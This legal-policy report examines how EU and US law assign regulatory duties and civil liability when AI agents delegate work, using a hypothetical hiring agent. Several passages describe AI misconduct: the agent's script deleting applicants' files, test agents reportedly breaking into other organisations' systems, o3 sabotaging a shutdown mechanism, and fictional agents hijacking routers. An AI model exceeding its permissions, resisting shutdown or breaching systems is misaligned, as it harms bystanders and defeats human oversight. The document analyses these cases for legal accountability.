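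If the script isn't an AI system in its own right, it has no provider under the Act. The vendor's duties should still cover the agent's writing and scheduling of the script, because managing the risks of an agent that can schedule programs includes considering what those programs might do. The script later runs under the recruiter's account. However, the recruiter's duties as a deployer concern the use of an AI system, and the recruiter may not be using one when the script runs.

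### What the Commission has said about agents

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission's help desk describes its thinking about agents as "only preliminary". It adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk.

The Commission is more specific about disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, the provider of a system that interacts directly with people has had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the Commission's final guidelines require agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting, including in systems with several agents. According to another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, an earlier draft required disclosure to people an agent encounters while carrying out its task, as well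 as to the person who gave it instructions.

The guidelines are not binding. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, but they were to apply only after formal adoption in all languages (European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026)). They appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November (InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026)).

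For the hiring agent, this duty works well when the orchestrator delegates, because it depends on contact with a person, not on the number of agents. A subagent that chats with an applicant has to disclose that it is AI and that it acts for the recruiter, just as the orchestrator would. But if a script sends the rejections a week later, the applicant is probably not interacting with an AI system, so there may be nothing to disclose.

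When several AI systems form part of a more complex one, the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat them as "a single AI system" in deciding whether the combination is high-risk, provided that their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". The stated aim is to prevent companies from avoiding the rules by splitting up a system. The principle also covers agents that coordinate through linked actions, if the actions or components together serve "an intended high-risk purpose". The law firm Arthur Cox summarises the principle more broadly, as requiring companies to assess complex and agentic systems as a whole.

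Suppose the vendor divides its product into modules for sorting, scoring and rejecting applications. The Act exempts some systems that do only a narrow procedural task, and a module that sorts applications into folders by job title might qualify if the vendor sold it alone. Under the draft, the sorting module can't use the exemption if the modules together materially influence who gets hired. Laboratory B's scores would also count as part of the combination because they directly influence the decision.

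The draft is less consistent about minor components. One paragraph lets procedural functions keep their exemption if they are genuinely separable and don't feed into the decision. A later paragraph removes the exemption from any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", with no mention of purpose or influence. If the Commission applied this literally, even a document converter would become high-risk by being part of an agent. The later paragraph also mistakenly cross-references a passage on the meaning of "natural persons", so the Commission may well revise it.

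A more serious limit is that the principle covers only classification. It can establish that a group of agents is one high-risk system, but not who the provider of that system is. If the vendor designed the whole combination, the vendor is clearly the provider. If the recruiter bought the scoring and rejecting tools from different companies and connected them, the recruiter may be the provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities under Article 25, which would be the place to address this question.

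The Commission published the high-risk guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026 and lists them as a draft on its website. Even a final version wouldn't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Do these duties suit agents?

Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. They think legislators deliberately left out the word "agent" so that the law would not need rewriting whenever the technology changed. They advise providers to spend less effort on classifying an agent's architecture and more on listing its external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

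Other legal scholars are less confident that the Act suits agents. Nannini and colleagues argue that it assumes separate technical products, stable risks and companies with fixed roles. Agents strain all of these assumptions because they adapt after sale, delegate, and act through chains of tools. Schnurr objects more specifically that the rule on changed purposes doesn't suit an agent whose effective purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

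These positions are compatible, since a definition can cover agents even if the duties attached to it fit them badly. If one copy of the hiring agent has permission only to read applications and another has permission to delete files in applicants' shared folders, both have the same purpose and legal category, but only the second can destroy somebody's family photographs. An office agent that its provider never intended for hiring could delete the same files, if given the same permission, without being high-risk.

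Nannini and colleagues partly answer this, because a provider that listed every external action would notice the permission to delete. They also point out that other EU laws, such as data protection rules, apply to agents alongside the Act. But the Act requires a provider to manage risks in this way only if the system is high-risk, and whether it is high-risk still depends on its purpose. The critics seem right that permissions deserve more weight.

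The draft guidelines partly address general-purpose agents. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. Taken literally, this could make many ordinary office assistants high-risk.

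A provider could avoid that result by clearly excluding hiring in all its materials. If its agent then ranked applicants while carrying out a broader instruction, the system would still not be "intended" for hiring, so the provider would have no high-risk duties. The user would acquire those duties only if giving the instruction counted as changing the agent's purpose. Schnurr asks the Commission for guidance on this case.

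### Which rearrangements change who has duties?

The table applies the rules to the five ways of rearranging the hiring agent's work, using the Commission's draft where it helps.

| Change | Who has duties afterwards | What could alter this |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Start subagents | The vendor, as before | The recruiter sets up subagents for a purpose the vendor never assessed |
| Call an outside model | The vendor for the system; laboratory B for its model and for cooperating with the vendor | B sells the model specifically for scoring applicants, which makes B the provider of a high-risk system too |
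| Split the task | The vendor, if it designed the parts to work together | The recruiter connects separate products, and may become the provider of the combination |
| Distil a smaller model | The vendor for the system; whoever trained the smaller model, if it is general-purpose | Somebody other than the vendor puts the model into a product already on sale, which may be a substantial modification |
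| Leave a program behind | Nobody for the program itself; the vendor for the agent that wrote it | A regulator treats the program as a component of the agent |

Starting subagents changes the duties least, provided the vendor planned for them. Leaving a program behind removes the most duties, because the program can affect applicants after every AI system has stopped. Splitting the task has the least predictable result. A recruiter that buys one product is a deployer, but one that assembles the same functions from three products might be a provider, with far more duties and probably less knowledge of how the parts work. Each part's vendor would also have a reason to describe it as a minor component of somebody else's system.

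### Testing before release

Duties also depend on when the work happens. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". A separate exemption covers systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research.

The exemption for testing became controversial after agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

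In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

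Some lawyers argue that the exemption excludes these tests from the Act. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The wording gives the lawyers a good argument. A laboratory testing a model before release is doing what the exemption describes. The Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather data and check that the system complies. An accidental escape doesn't obviously turn the exercise into that kind of testing, because no one planned a field trial.

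But the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market. If a company was testing a model it already sold, the exemption shouldn't apply. If it was testing a new version, the Commission could argue, in line with its guidelines on general-purpose models, that this was still the same model. The Commission can also point to the Act's preamble, which frees some models from duties if a company uses them purely internally, but not models with systemic risk.

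Schnurr warns that reading the exemption too broadly could undermine the Act, a particular worry for the most capable models, which are often still unreleased. But too narrow a reading could affect common and fairly harmless practices, such as putting an unreleased model on a public comparison site, showing it to a random share of users or giving selected customers a preview. The Act provides a way to test high-risk systems in the real world, with a registered plan and consent from the people involved, but it has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

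In these incidents, the companies failed to keep their agents inside a test. The Commission could treat that failure as a breach of the duty to assess and reduce risks without deciding that every preview counts as a release, because in a preview a company deliberately gives outsiders access to a model.

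## Who is liable when harm passes through a chain of agents?

Fines under the AI Act go to public authorities, so the job applicant whose family photographs have disappeared has to sue someone to get compensation. There are several kinds of claim, and courts examine something different in each.

| Type of claim | What the court examines | What the claimant must prove |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Negligence | One person's or company's conduct | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable loss |
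| Agency or vicarious liability | A relationship | Somebody committed a wrong while doing work that another party had entrusted to them |
| Product liability | A product and its components | The product was defective, and the defect caused a type of damage that the law covers |
| Contract | A promise | The defendant made the claimant a promise, broke it, and so caused a loss |

The hiring agent caused two harms that could lead to a claim. A script it wrote deleted the photographs, and it rejected applicants. Rejecting late applicants is usually lawful, so suppose the agent also rejected everyone whom laboratory B's model scored below a cut-off, and that the model consistently marked down applicants over 50.

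### Negligence and the "autonomous AI" defence

The applicant who lost the photographs would probably sue the recruiter first, for giving an agent permission to delete files in other people's folders. Read-only access would have prevented the loss. The recruiter can reply that it bought a finished product and had no reason to expect it to delete files. The vendor can reply that the recruiter chose the permissions. Laboratory A can reply that it supplied a general-purpose model and that the vendor decided what to connect it to.

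Each reply may be reasonable. If a court accepts all three, it will find nobody negligent and the applicant will get nothing, even if everyone agrees on what happened.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It covers the laboratory, the vendor and the recruiter, regardless of how many subagents were involved.

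The law probably changes less than it seems to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which a defendant had used this defence successfully. Claimants must still prove every element of negligence. Two business groups objected that the bill might exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault, but the enacted version expressly allows that evidence.

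A defendant in California can therefore still blame another company, though not the AI. The defendant can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. That argument is uncomfortably close to the banned defence, but it at least leads the court to ask what testing the defendant did.

The best-known attempt to blame the AI is Air Canada's. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. According to a BBC report cited by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.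 The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including both static pages and the chatbot.

Moffatt v. Air Canada is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and it involved only one chatbot. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a customer to have reasonably relied on a careless false statement. Neither group of job applicants relied on such a statement. The reasoning would apply more directly if one of the recruiter's subagents gave an applicant the wrong closing date.

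In the EU, negligence is a matter of national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have let claimants demand evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, required courts to presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

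Negligence law is of little use to the rejected applicants anywhere, because it rarely compensates people for losing the chance of a job. They would have to rely on discrimination law.

### When a software vendor acts for an employer

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit at work. If a human assistant had carelessly deleted the folders, the recruiter would owe compensation even if it had trained and supervised the assistant perfectly. An AI agent is not a legal person (though some proposals would give it a legal identity), so it can't commit the wrong that would make the employer liable. The applicant has to show instead that the recruiter itself was careless. Replacing the assistant with software can therefore make the same claim harder to win.

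However, the company behind the software can be an agent in the legal sense. The main ruling on this is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

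Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting candidates. The test depends on what the employer delegated, whether a person or a program does the work. Lin dismissed the separate claim that Workday was an employment agency because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday finds workers for employers.

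At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers using the tool wouldn't know, so they wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. Unless the vendor were liable as their agent, it seemed nobody would be.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar gap in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, about an agency that supplied credit scores to banks. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if the bank relies heavily on it. In both cases, as in AlienChat, splitting the work between companies didn't free the supplier from responsibility.

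The test in Mobley is close to delegation-invariant, because it depends on the function performed, not on how many agents perform it. But Judge Lin contrasted Workday's alleged role with software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way", and a script that rejects everyone who missed the recruiter's deadline is software of that kind. The ruling also concerns a vendor that deals directly with employers. Laboratory B received its task from the vendor's orchestrator, so it could argue that no employer had delegated anything to it.

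**The case since 2024.** Lin was deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, so she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) calls the standard for this step a "low bar" and reports that Mobley met it by alleging a single policy, the use of Workday's AI recommendation system.

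In June 2026 Lin also let applicants outside California pursue claims under that state's law, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) adds that she allowed a claim that the software uses signs such as employment gaps as a proxy for disability. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools don't make hiring decisions.

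On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues in its filings that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of these people. It also argues that the lawsuit concerns three separate features, built by two companies, trained on different data and set up differently by each customer. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

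Mobley describes one recommendation system, while Workday describes three features with many configurations. The number of systems could help decide whether 15,000 people can sue together or have to pursue their claims job by job.

Workday also points out that the claimants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. Most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence, so this similarity doesn't show whether the features disadvantaged older applicants. A more useful comparison would test whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, where the features were on than where they were off. According to Workday, the data in the case don't include applicants' ages.

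The applicants over 50 in the hiring example have a reasonable claim against the recruiter. US law can make an employer liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if the employer didn't intend to exclude them. In the EU, once applicants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. In the US, the applicants could also sue the vendor as the recruiter's agent. A claim against laboratory B would be the most difficult, though its model produced the biased scores. The applicants would need to find out that B was involved, prove that its scores led to the rejections, and show that B was acting for the employer.

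### The EU's rules on defective software

A product liability claim can succeed even if no one was careless. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

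Software is a product under the Directive, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. According to the recitals, information and "the mere source code of software" are not products. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

A component is any item integrated into a product or connected with it. This includes a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product couldn't perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data in a navigation system. The manufacturer is liable for a defective component if the connection was within its control, meaning that it made the connection itself, or authorised or consented to somebody else making it. A manufacturer also keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply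 updates.

These definitions fit the hiring agent fairly well. If the vendor built the connections to laboratory B's model, the model is a component, whether or not it is also part of the "AI system" under the AI Act. If B replaces the model with a worse one, the vendor is liable for the result. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software or a service within its control, or a missing safety update. One example in the recitals is a smart television sold with a video application that the buyer has to download separately. If the application is defective, the manufacturers of the television and the application are both liable.

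Liability is less clear if the orchestrator finds a scoring service on the internet during a run. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. The vendor could argue that it did no more than that, and the applicant could answer that the vendor's own product made the connection. The applicant seems to have the better argument, because the recital appears to be about other people adding things to a product, not a product adding things to itself.

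Nobody sold the script, so it is hard to treat it as one of the vendor's products. Oddly, the recruiter might count as its manufacturer, because the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

The applicant can argue more simply that the agent was the defective product because it wrote a script that deleted other people's files. The recitals support this argument because they hold a manufacturer liable for harm from a product it designed to be able to "develop unexpected behaviour". The claim works even if the script is outside the system, because the applicant has to prove only that the defect caused the deletion, not that the agent was still running at the time.

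The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, but only for natural persons. It excludes data used even partly for professional purposes. Family photographs qualify, but an applicant's portfolio in the same folder probably does not. A portrait that the applicant also uses on a CV could be excluded too.

Compensation covers material losses, including the cost of recovering files. An applicant with a free backup may have no material loss, and one without a backup has lost files with little market value. Whether the applicant can claim for distress depends on national law. Data protection law might be a better route, because it allows compensation for non-material harm when a company fails to keep personal data secure.

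The rejected applicants can't use the Directive to claim for the rejection itself, because its recitals state that discrimination alone doesn't trigger liability. That claim fails even if the hiring agent is clearly defective.

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate. Courts can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form.

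The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court must also presume the causal link. Where technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. Under the recitals, a claimant suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works to benefit from this rule. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

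Deleting strangers' photographs while filling a vacancy looks like an obvious malfunction, so the applicant may have little trouble proving the defect. It may be harder to prove that the vendor's agent was responsible, because a member of staff or another program could also have deleted the files. The vendor may have a record of the agent writing the script, but the record of the script running is on the recruiter's server. The recruiter isn't necessarily a manufacturer, so it might not be a defendant in the product claim, and the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

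The vendor can also defend itself by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect at any time while the vendor controlled the product. This would be difficult to prove for file deletion, which a vendor can easily test for, but easier for an unusual interaction between three companies' models.

### National law at the December deadline

EU member states and Northern Ireland have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists twelve more countries with draft laws. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along of these and aimed to finish in the autumn. Seven others had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and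 Spain had made no known public progress.

In a country that misses the deadline, an applicant can't rely on the Directive directly against a private company. Courts there have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the applicant may have a claim against the state.

The Directive mostly bars countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules, but some differences remain. Finland will deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Reed Smith also notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier for claimants to use the presumptions for complex cases, which may conflict with the Directive. A business group has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions (Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*).

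Products already on the market stay under the old rules, which don't mention software. The law firm Jones Day warns in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that a substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring an older product under the new rules. Under the recitals, only a substantial modification creates a new product, so a routine update probably wouldn't be enough. A hiring agent whose vendor keeps adding tools could count as substantially modified fairly soon.

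### Contracts and thinly funded vendors

Applicants usually have no contract with the vendor or either laboratory, so they can't sue any of them for breach of contract. A recruiter that has compensated applicants can try to recover the money from the vendor, which can then try to recover it from its suppliers. If the vendor owes €100,000 because of laboratory B's model, but its contract with B caps B's liability at a year's fees of €5,000, the vendor bears the other €95,000. A large laboratory can often insist on such a cap, so much of the loss may stay with the smaller company that used its model.

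The Directive doesn't let companies use contracts to limit their liability to the injured person. An applicant with a valid product claim can still sue B for the full amount, whatever B and the vendor agreed. Small software companies can, however, ask the manufacturer that uses their component to give up its right to recover money from them.

A cap matters less if the vendor can't pay anyway. Suppose a court would assign 70% of a €100,000 loss to the vendor and 30% to laboratory A, and the vendor has only €10,000 and no insurance. If each company owes only its own share, the applicants receive €10,000 from the vendor and €30,000 from A, or €40,000 in total. Under joint and several liability, they can claim the full loss from either company, so A pays the €90,000 that the vendor can't and is left with a nearly worthless claim against the vendor. The Directive uses joint and several liability,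 which gives laboratories a reason to check whether their customers are insured.

This helps only if the laboratory is liable. If A's model had no defect and the vendor's design caused the deletion, A owes nothing and the applicants receive €10,000. The Directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for people in this position but doesn't require them to. A company could also deliberately put a thinly funded vendor between itself and the public. Under Lin's ruling, an employer can't escape liability by delegating its hiring, but no such rule makes a model developer liable for what its customers do.

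A duty to keep records would help with a different problem, proving what happened. In the Workday case, a record of which applicants the software had scored would settle much of the argument, possibly in Workday's favour. For the photographs, someone would need to record which run created the script and on whose instructions.

Under the Directive's recitals, missing logs count as a breach of safety rules, and so as a ground for presuming a defect, but only if another law requires the product to keep them. For hiring systems, the AI Act's logging duties don't start until December 2027. Even then, companies will have to keep the logs for a minimum of only six months, while claimants have three years to sue under the Directive after they learn of the damage, the defect and whom to hold liable. Keeping the logs for as long as someone can bring a claim would be a simple improvement, although they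 contain applicants' personal data, so there are privacy reasons to delete them.

### Is there a gap for model developers?

The argument that existing law is enough rests mainly on how courts have handled attempts to avoid responsibility. Air Canada lost when it tried this, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee could find no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI. In Mobley, the US District Court for the Northern District of California saw no need to wait for new legislation because Congress had already included agents in the definition of an employer. The companies closest to the harm also choose the agent's permissions and can buy insurance. Making a laboratory pay for every customer's mistake could lead it to refuse small customers or charge them much more.

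But one company's liability doesn't make the model's developer liable too. Laboratory A may be the only company able to correct a tendency in the weights, while the vendor can only guard against it. To win a negligence claim against A, an applicant would need something like internal tests showing that the model sometimes deletes files beyond its task, along with proof that A failed to warn the vendor. An outsider is unlikely to have either. AB 316 doesn't make a claimant's case easier to prove. One of its supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, acknowledged this and called for a fuller liability regime.

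The gap is narrower in the EU, because the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the product, but the component maker has a defence if the defect is due to the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. Laboratory A would argue that the vendor gave the agent permission to delete files and didn't require anyone to approve the script. A claimant would need evidence that the model was unsafe even in a sensibly designed product, which could take a lot of expensive testing because a model's behaviour depends so much on its scaffold.

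Distillation can remove a model's developer from the chain of liability. If laboratory A trained the small model and supplied it to the vendor, A made a component. If the vendor trained the small model on the outputs of A's main model, the vendor made it, and A's model isn't part of the subagents. A might then not be liable for a flaw the small model learned from A's model, because outputs used as training data are probably information, not a product.

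In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about a chatbot app to proceed in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a lawsuit over a teenager's death. One of the claims was against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

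There seems to be a gap for model developers, but it has more to do with evidence than with the absence of a legal duty. The Directive's disclosure rules and presumptions address it more directly than AB 316 does, though only for the losses the Directive covers. Extending similar rules to negligence and discrimination claims against developers would help both groups of applicants more than holding developers automatically liable for everything their models do. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have done part of this.

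Two bills in the US Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish certain technical documentation. Both bills will lapse if Congress hasn't passed them when its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

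## Does the law need to tell one AI agent from another?

The job applicants can bring claims only against people or companies, and a court can decide those claims without counting the AI agents involved. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that such claims won't be enough for much longer. It predicts that agents will work for long periods with little supervision, and that courts will then sometimes need to penalise the agents themselves, which they can't do without telling one agent from another.

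### Thin and thick identity

Their main example is a story set in 2030, in which a phone owner accepts an offer to speed up a slow home internet connection. An agent running on a fictional Claude 6.1 starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7, and sends out small Qwen models to probe nearby routers. The household's Alexa helps coordinate. The Qwen agents also consult MeshBoost, an AI-powered service that maps networks.

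Three months later, two FBI agents arrive. The home network has been connecting through other people's routers, including a defence contractor's, using their default passwords. The record lists a version of Claude that nobody recognises, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

Thin identity ties each act to a human principal. Investigators need to know whose agent made the connection before they can ask whether that person was careless. Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity to the checks banks make on their customers. They expect people to resist it, because anyone who uses agents risks being sued and so has a reason to keep them hard to trace. Starting a new instance of a model is also far easier than stealing somebody's identity.

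Thick identity means sorting the agents themselves into lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals. An agent has a goal in this sense if it keeps acting in ways that tend to bring about a particular result, whether or not it is conscious.

The argument for thick identity is based on a comparison between AI agents and employees. If a Walmart employee killed somebody, it would be perverse for the law to hold only Walmart liable, because the employee knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out, while Walmart may have had no warning. Similarly, a user can choose a good AI agent and instruct it carefully but still be unable to check every decision, because doing so would cost more than the agent saves. A penalty that interferes with the agent's own goals could change its behaviour where a penalty for the user would not.

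### Weights, instances and conversations

A penalty has to fall on the right unit. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose everybody blames Anna for whatever Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna. Punishing Anna then has no effect on Betty. Suppose instead that each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes and move her savings to Betty before a court can take them. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

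None of the obvious technical units reliably matches an agent's goals:

- **Weights.** All eighteen Claude instances in the story (the original and its copies) have the same weights, but so do the instances working for every other customer. A sanction on the weights would hit all of them and miss the GPT-7 and Qwen agents. Instances with the same weights can also have opposing goals. One may have instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book the same traveller to Copenhagen.
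- **Instances.** If the eighteen instances all pursue one goal, stopping one leaves seventeen to carry on. Many instances also last only minutes, so there may be nothing left to sanction.
- **Conversations.** Somebody can copy a conversation halfway through, and both copies then continue from the same history. Neither is obviously the original. A long-running agent may also change its weights, its instructions and its memory one after another until nothing from the first conversation remains.

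There is a little evidence about which unit a model's behaviour tracks. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but the models may just have been responding to a more dramatic prompt.

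AI safety researchers also mean several different things by "the same AI". Two actions might come from the same AI because they share any of the following:

| What the actions share | In the hiring agent |
| :- | :- |
| Weights | The five subagents match each other, but not the orchestrator |
| Context | The orchestrator's successive turns match; an ordinary subagent starts with a context of its own |
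| Memory | All the agents that can read and write the same notes match, whatever model they run on |
| Reward during training | The orchestrator and subagents match if laboratory A trained them together and rewarded the joint result |
| Role in training | Subagents trained to read applications match; a model trained to criticise their work does not |

These distinctions matter most to people worried about collusion. Instances with the same weights are more likely to share a hidden goal, while instances with a shared memory are better able to plan together. A court deciding on a sanction instead needs to know whose plans would suffer if the court took a particular sum of money.

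### How an Algorithmic Corporation would work

Arbel and colleagues don't try to discover which agents share goals. They propose a new kind of company, the Algorithmic Corporation or "A-corp", and expect agents to sort themselves into such companies. It would work like this:

1. One or more people set up the A-corp and disclose that they own it. A public registry records any change of owner.
2. The A-corp becomes a legal person, like an ordinary company. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
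3. The owners give a secret digital key to an AI manager, which can then do anything the law allows the A-corp to do.
4. The manager issues limited permissions, called tokens, to subordinate AIs. One Claude instance might be able to inspect network settings but not change them, while another can spend up to $100.
5. Each act carries a digital certificate. A bank checks it against the registry and sees whether the token covers the payment. It doesn't need to know which AI is asking.
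6. If the A-corp causes harm, the victim sues it and a court can seize its assets. Investigators can trace the token back to the key and the human owners.

An ordinary employer can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job. An A-corp couldn't make that argument about a subagent, because any act under its certificate would count as its own. If the hiring agent were an A-corp and gave laboratory B's model a token to reject applicants, the rejections would be the A-corp's acts, just as if the orchestrator had sent them.

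Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car never chose to deal with its owner, and two parties to an illegal sale may both prefer anonymity. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that take significant actions in public to register, and businesses to check the agents' certificates. A business that failed to check might share liability for harm the agent caused. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

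This scheme is weak because many harmful acts don't need a certificate. In the story, the agents got into the routers with default passwords, and those routers wouldn't have required a token. The script that deletes the applicants' photographs could use the recruiter's ordinary login. Under the scheme's own rules, if an act carries no certificate, the A-corp has legally done nothing. Certificates would therefore work much better for contracts and payments than for break-ins and accidents. Requiring companies that sell computing power to check certificates would help somewhat, because investigators could find out who had paid to run the agent.

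### Would the need for compute keep an A-corp coherent?

The proposal's most original claim is that A-corps would develop thick identities without anybody designing them. Arbel and colleagues start from what they call the resource constraint thesis. An agent needs resources to pursue any goal, above all compute, since it can't run without it. Under their scheme, agents would hold these resources through A-corps.

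An AI manager that wants to keep the resources for its own goals should therefore give broad permissions only to AIs it is confident share those goals, and give the rest narrow tokens. An AI with broad permissions and different goals may spend the money on something else, or break the law and expose the A-corp to a lawsuit. In the flight example, the Istanbul agent might let the Copenhagen agent research taxis to the airport but not buy tickets.

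Managers will sometimes misjudge this, and the agents inside the A-corp will then compete to spend its money. The A-corp will run out of compute and stop operating. The A-corps that survive should be those whose agents work towards compatible goals.

This account reasonably explains why a manager would restrict permissions, but it is less convincing on how sanctions would reach the agents.

First, the owners control the money. Suppose a court takes €40,000 from an A-corp that earns its owner €200,000 a year. The owner will probably replace the money, and the AI manager will carry on as before. The sanction has then worked on the human, and sanctioning a human requires only thin identity. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that owners won't naturally want an AI to spend the A-corp's money on the AI's own goals, and that they might take all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp.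 The paper suggests that owners of successful A-corps might instead pay their AIs a kind of salary.

Bankruptcy also depends on whether an A-corp loses money, so one that profits from harming people can survive. Suppose an A-corp can gain €10,000 from a shortcut that costs other people €30,000, and victims sue successfully one time in five. The expected damages are €6,000, so the A-corp gains €4,000 on average and is more likely to survive than a law-abiding competitor. Courts can make up for this with larger penalties, as they can with human companies, but they can't take more than the A-corp has.

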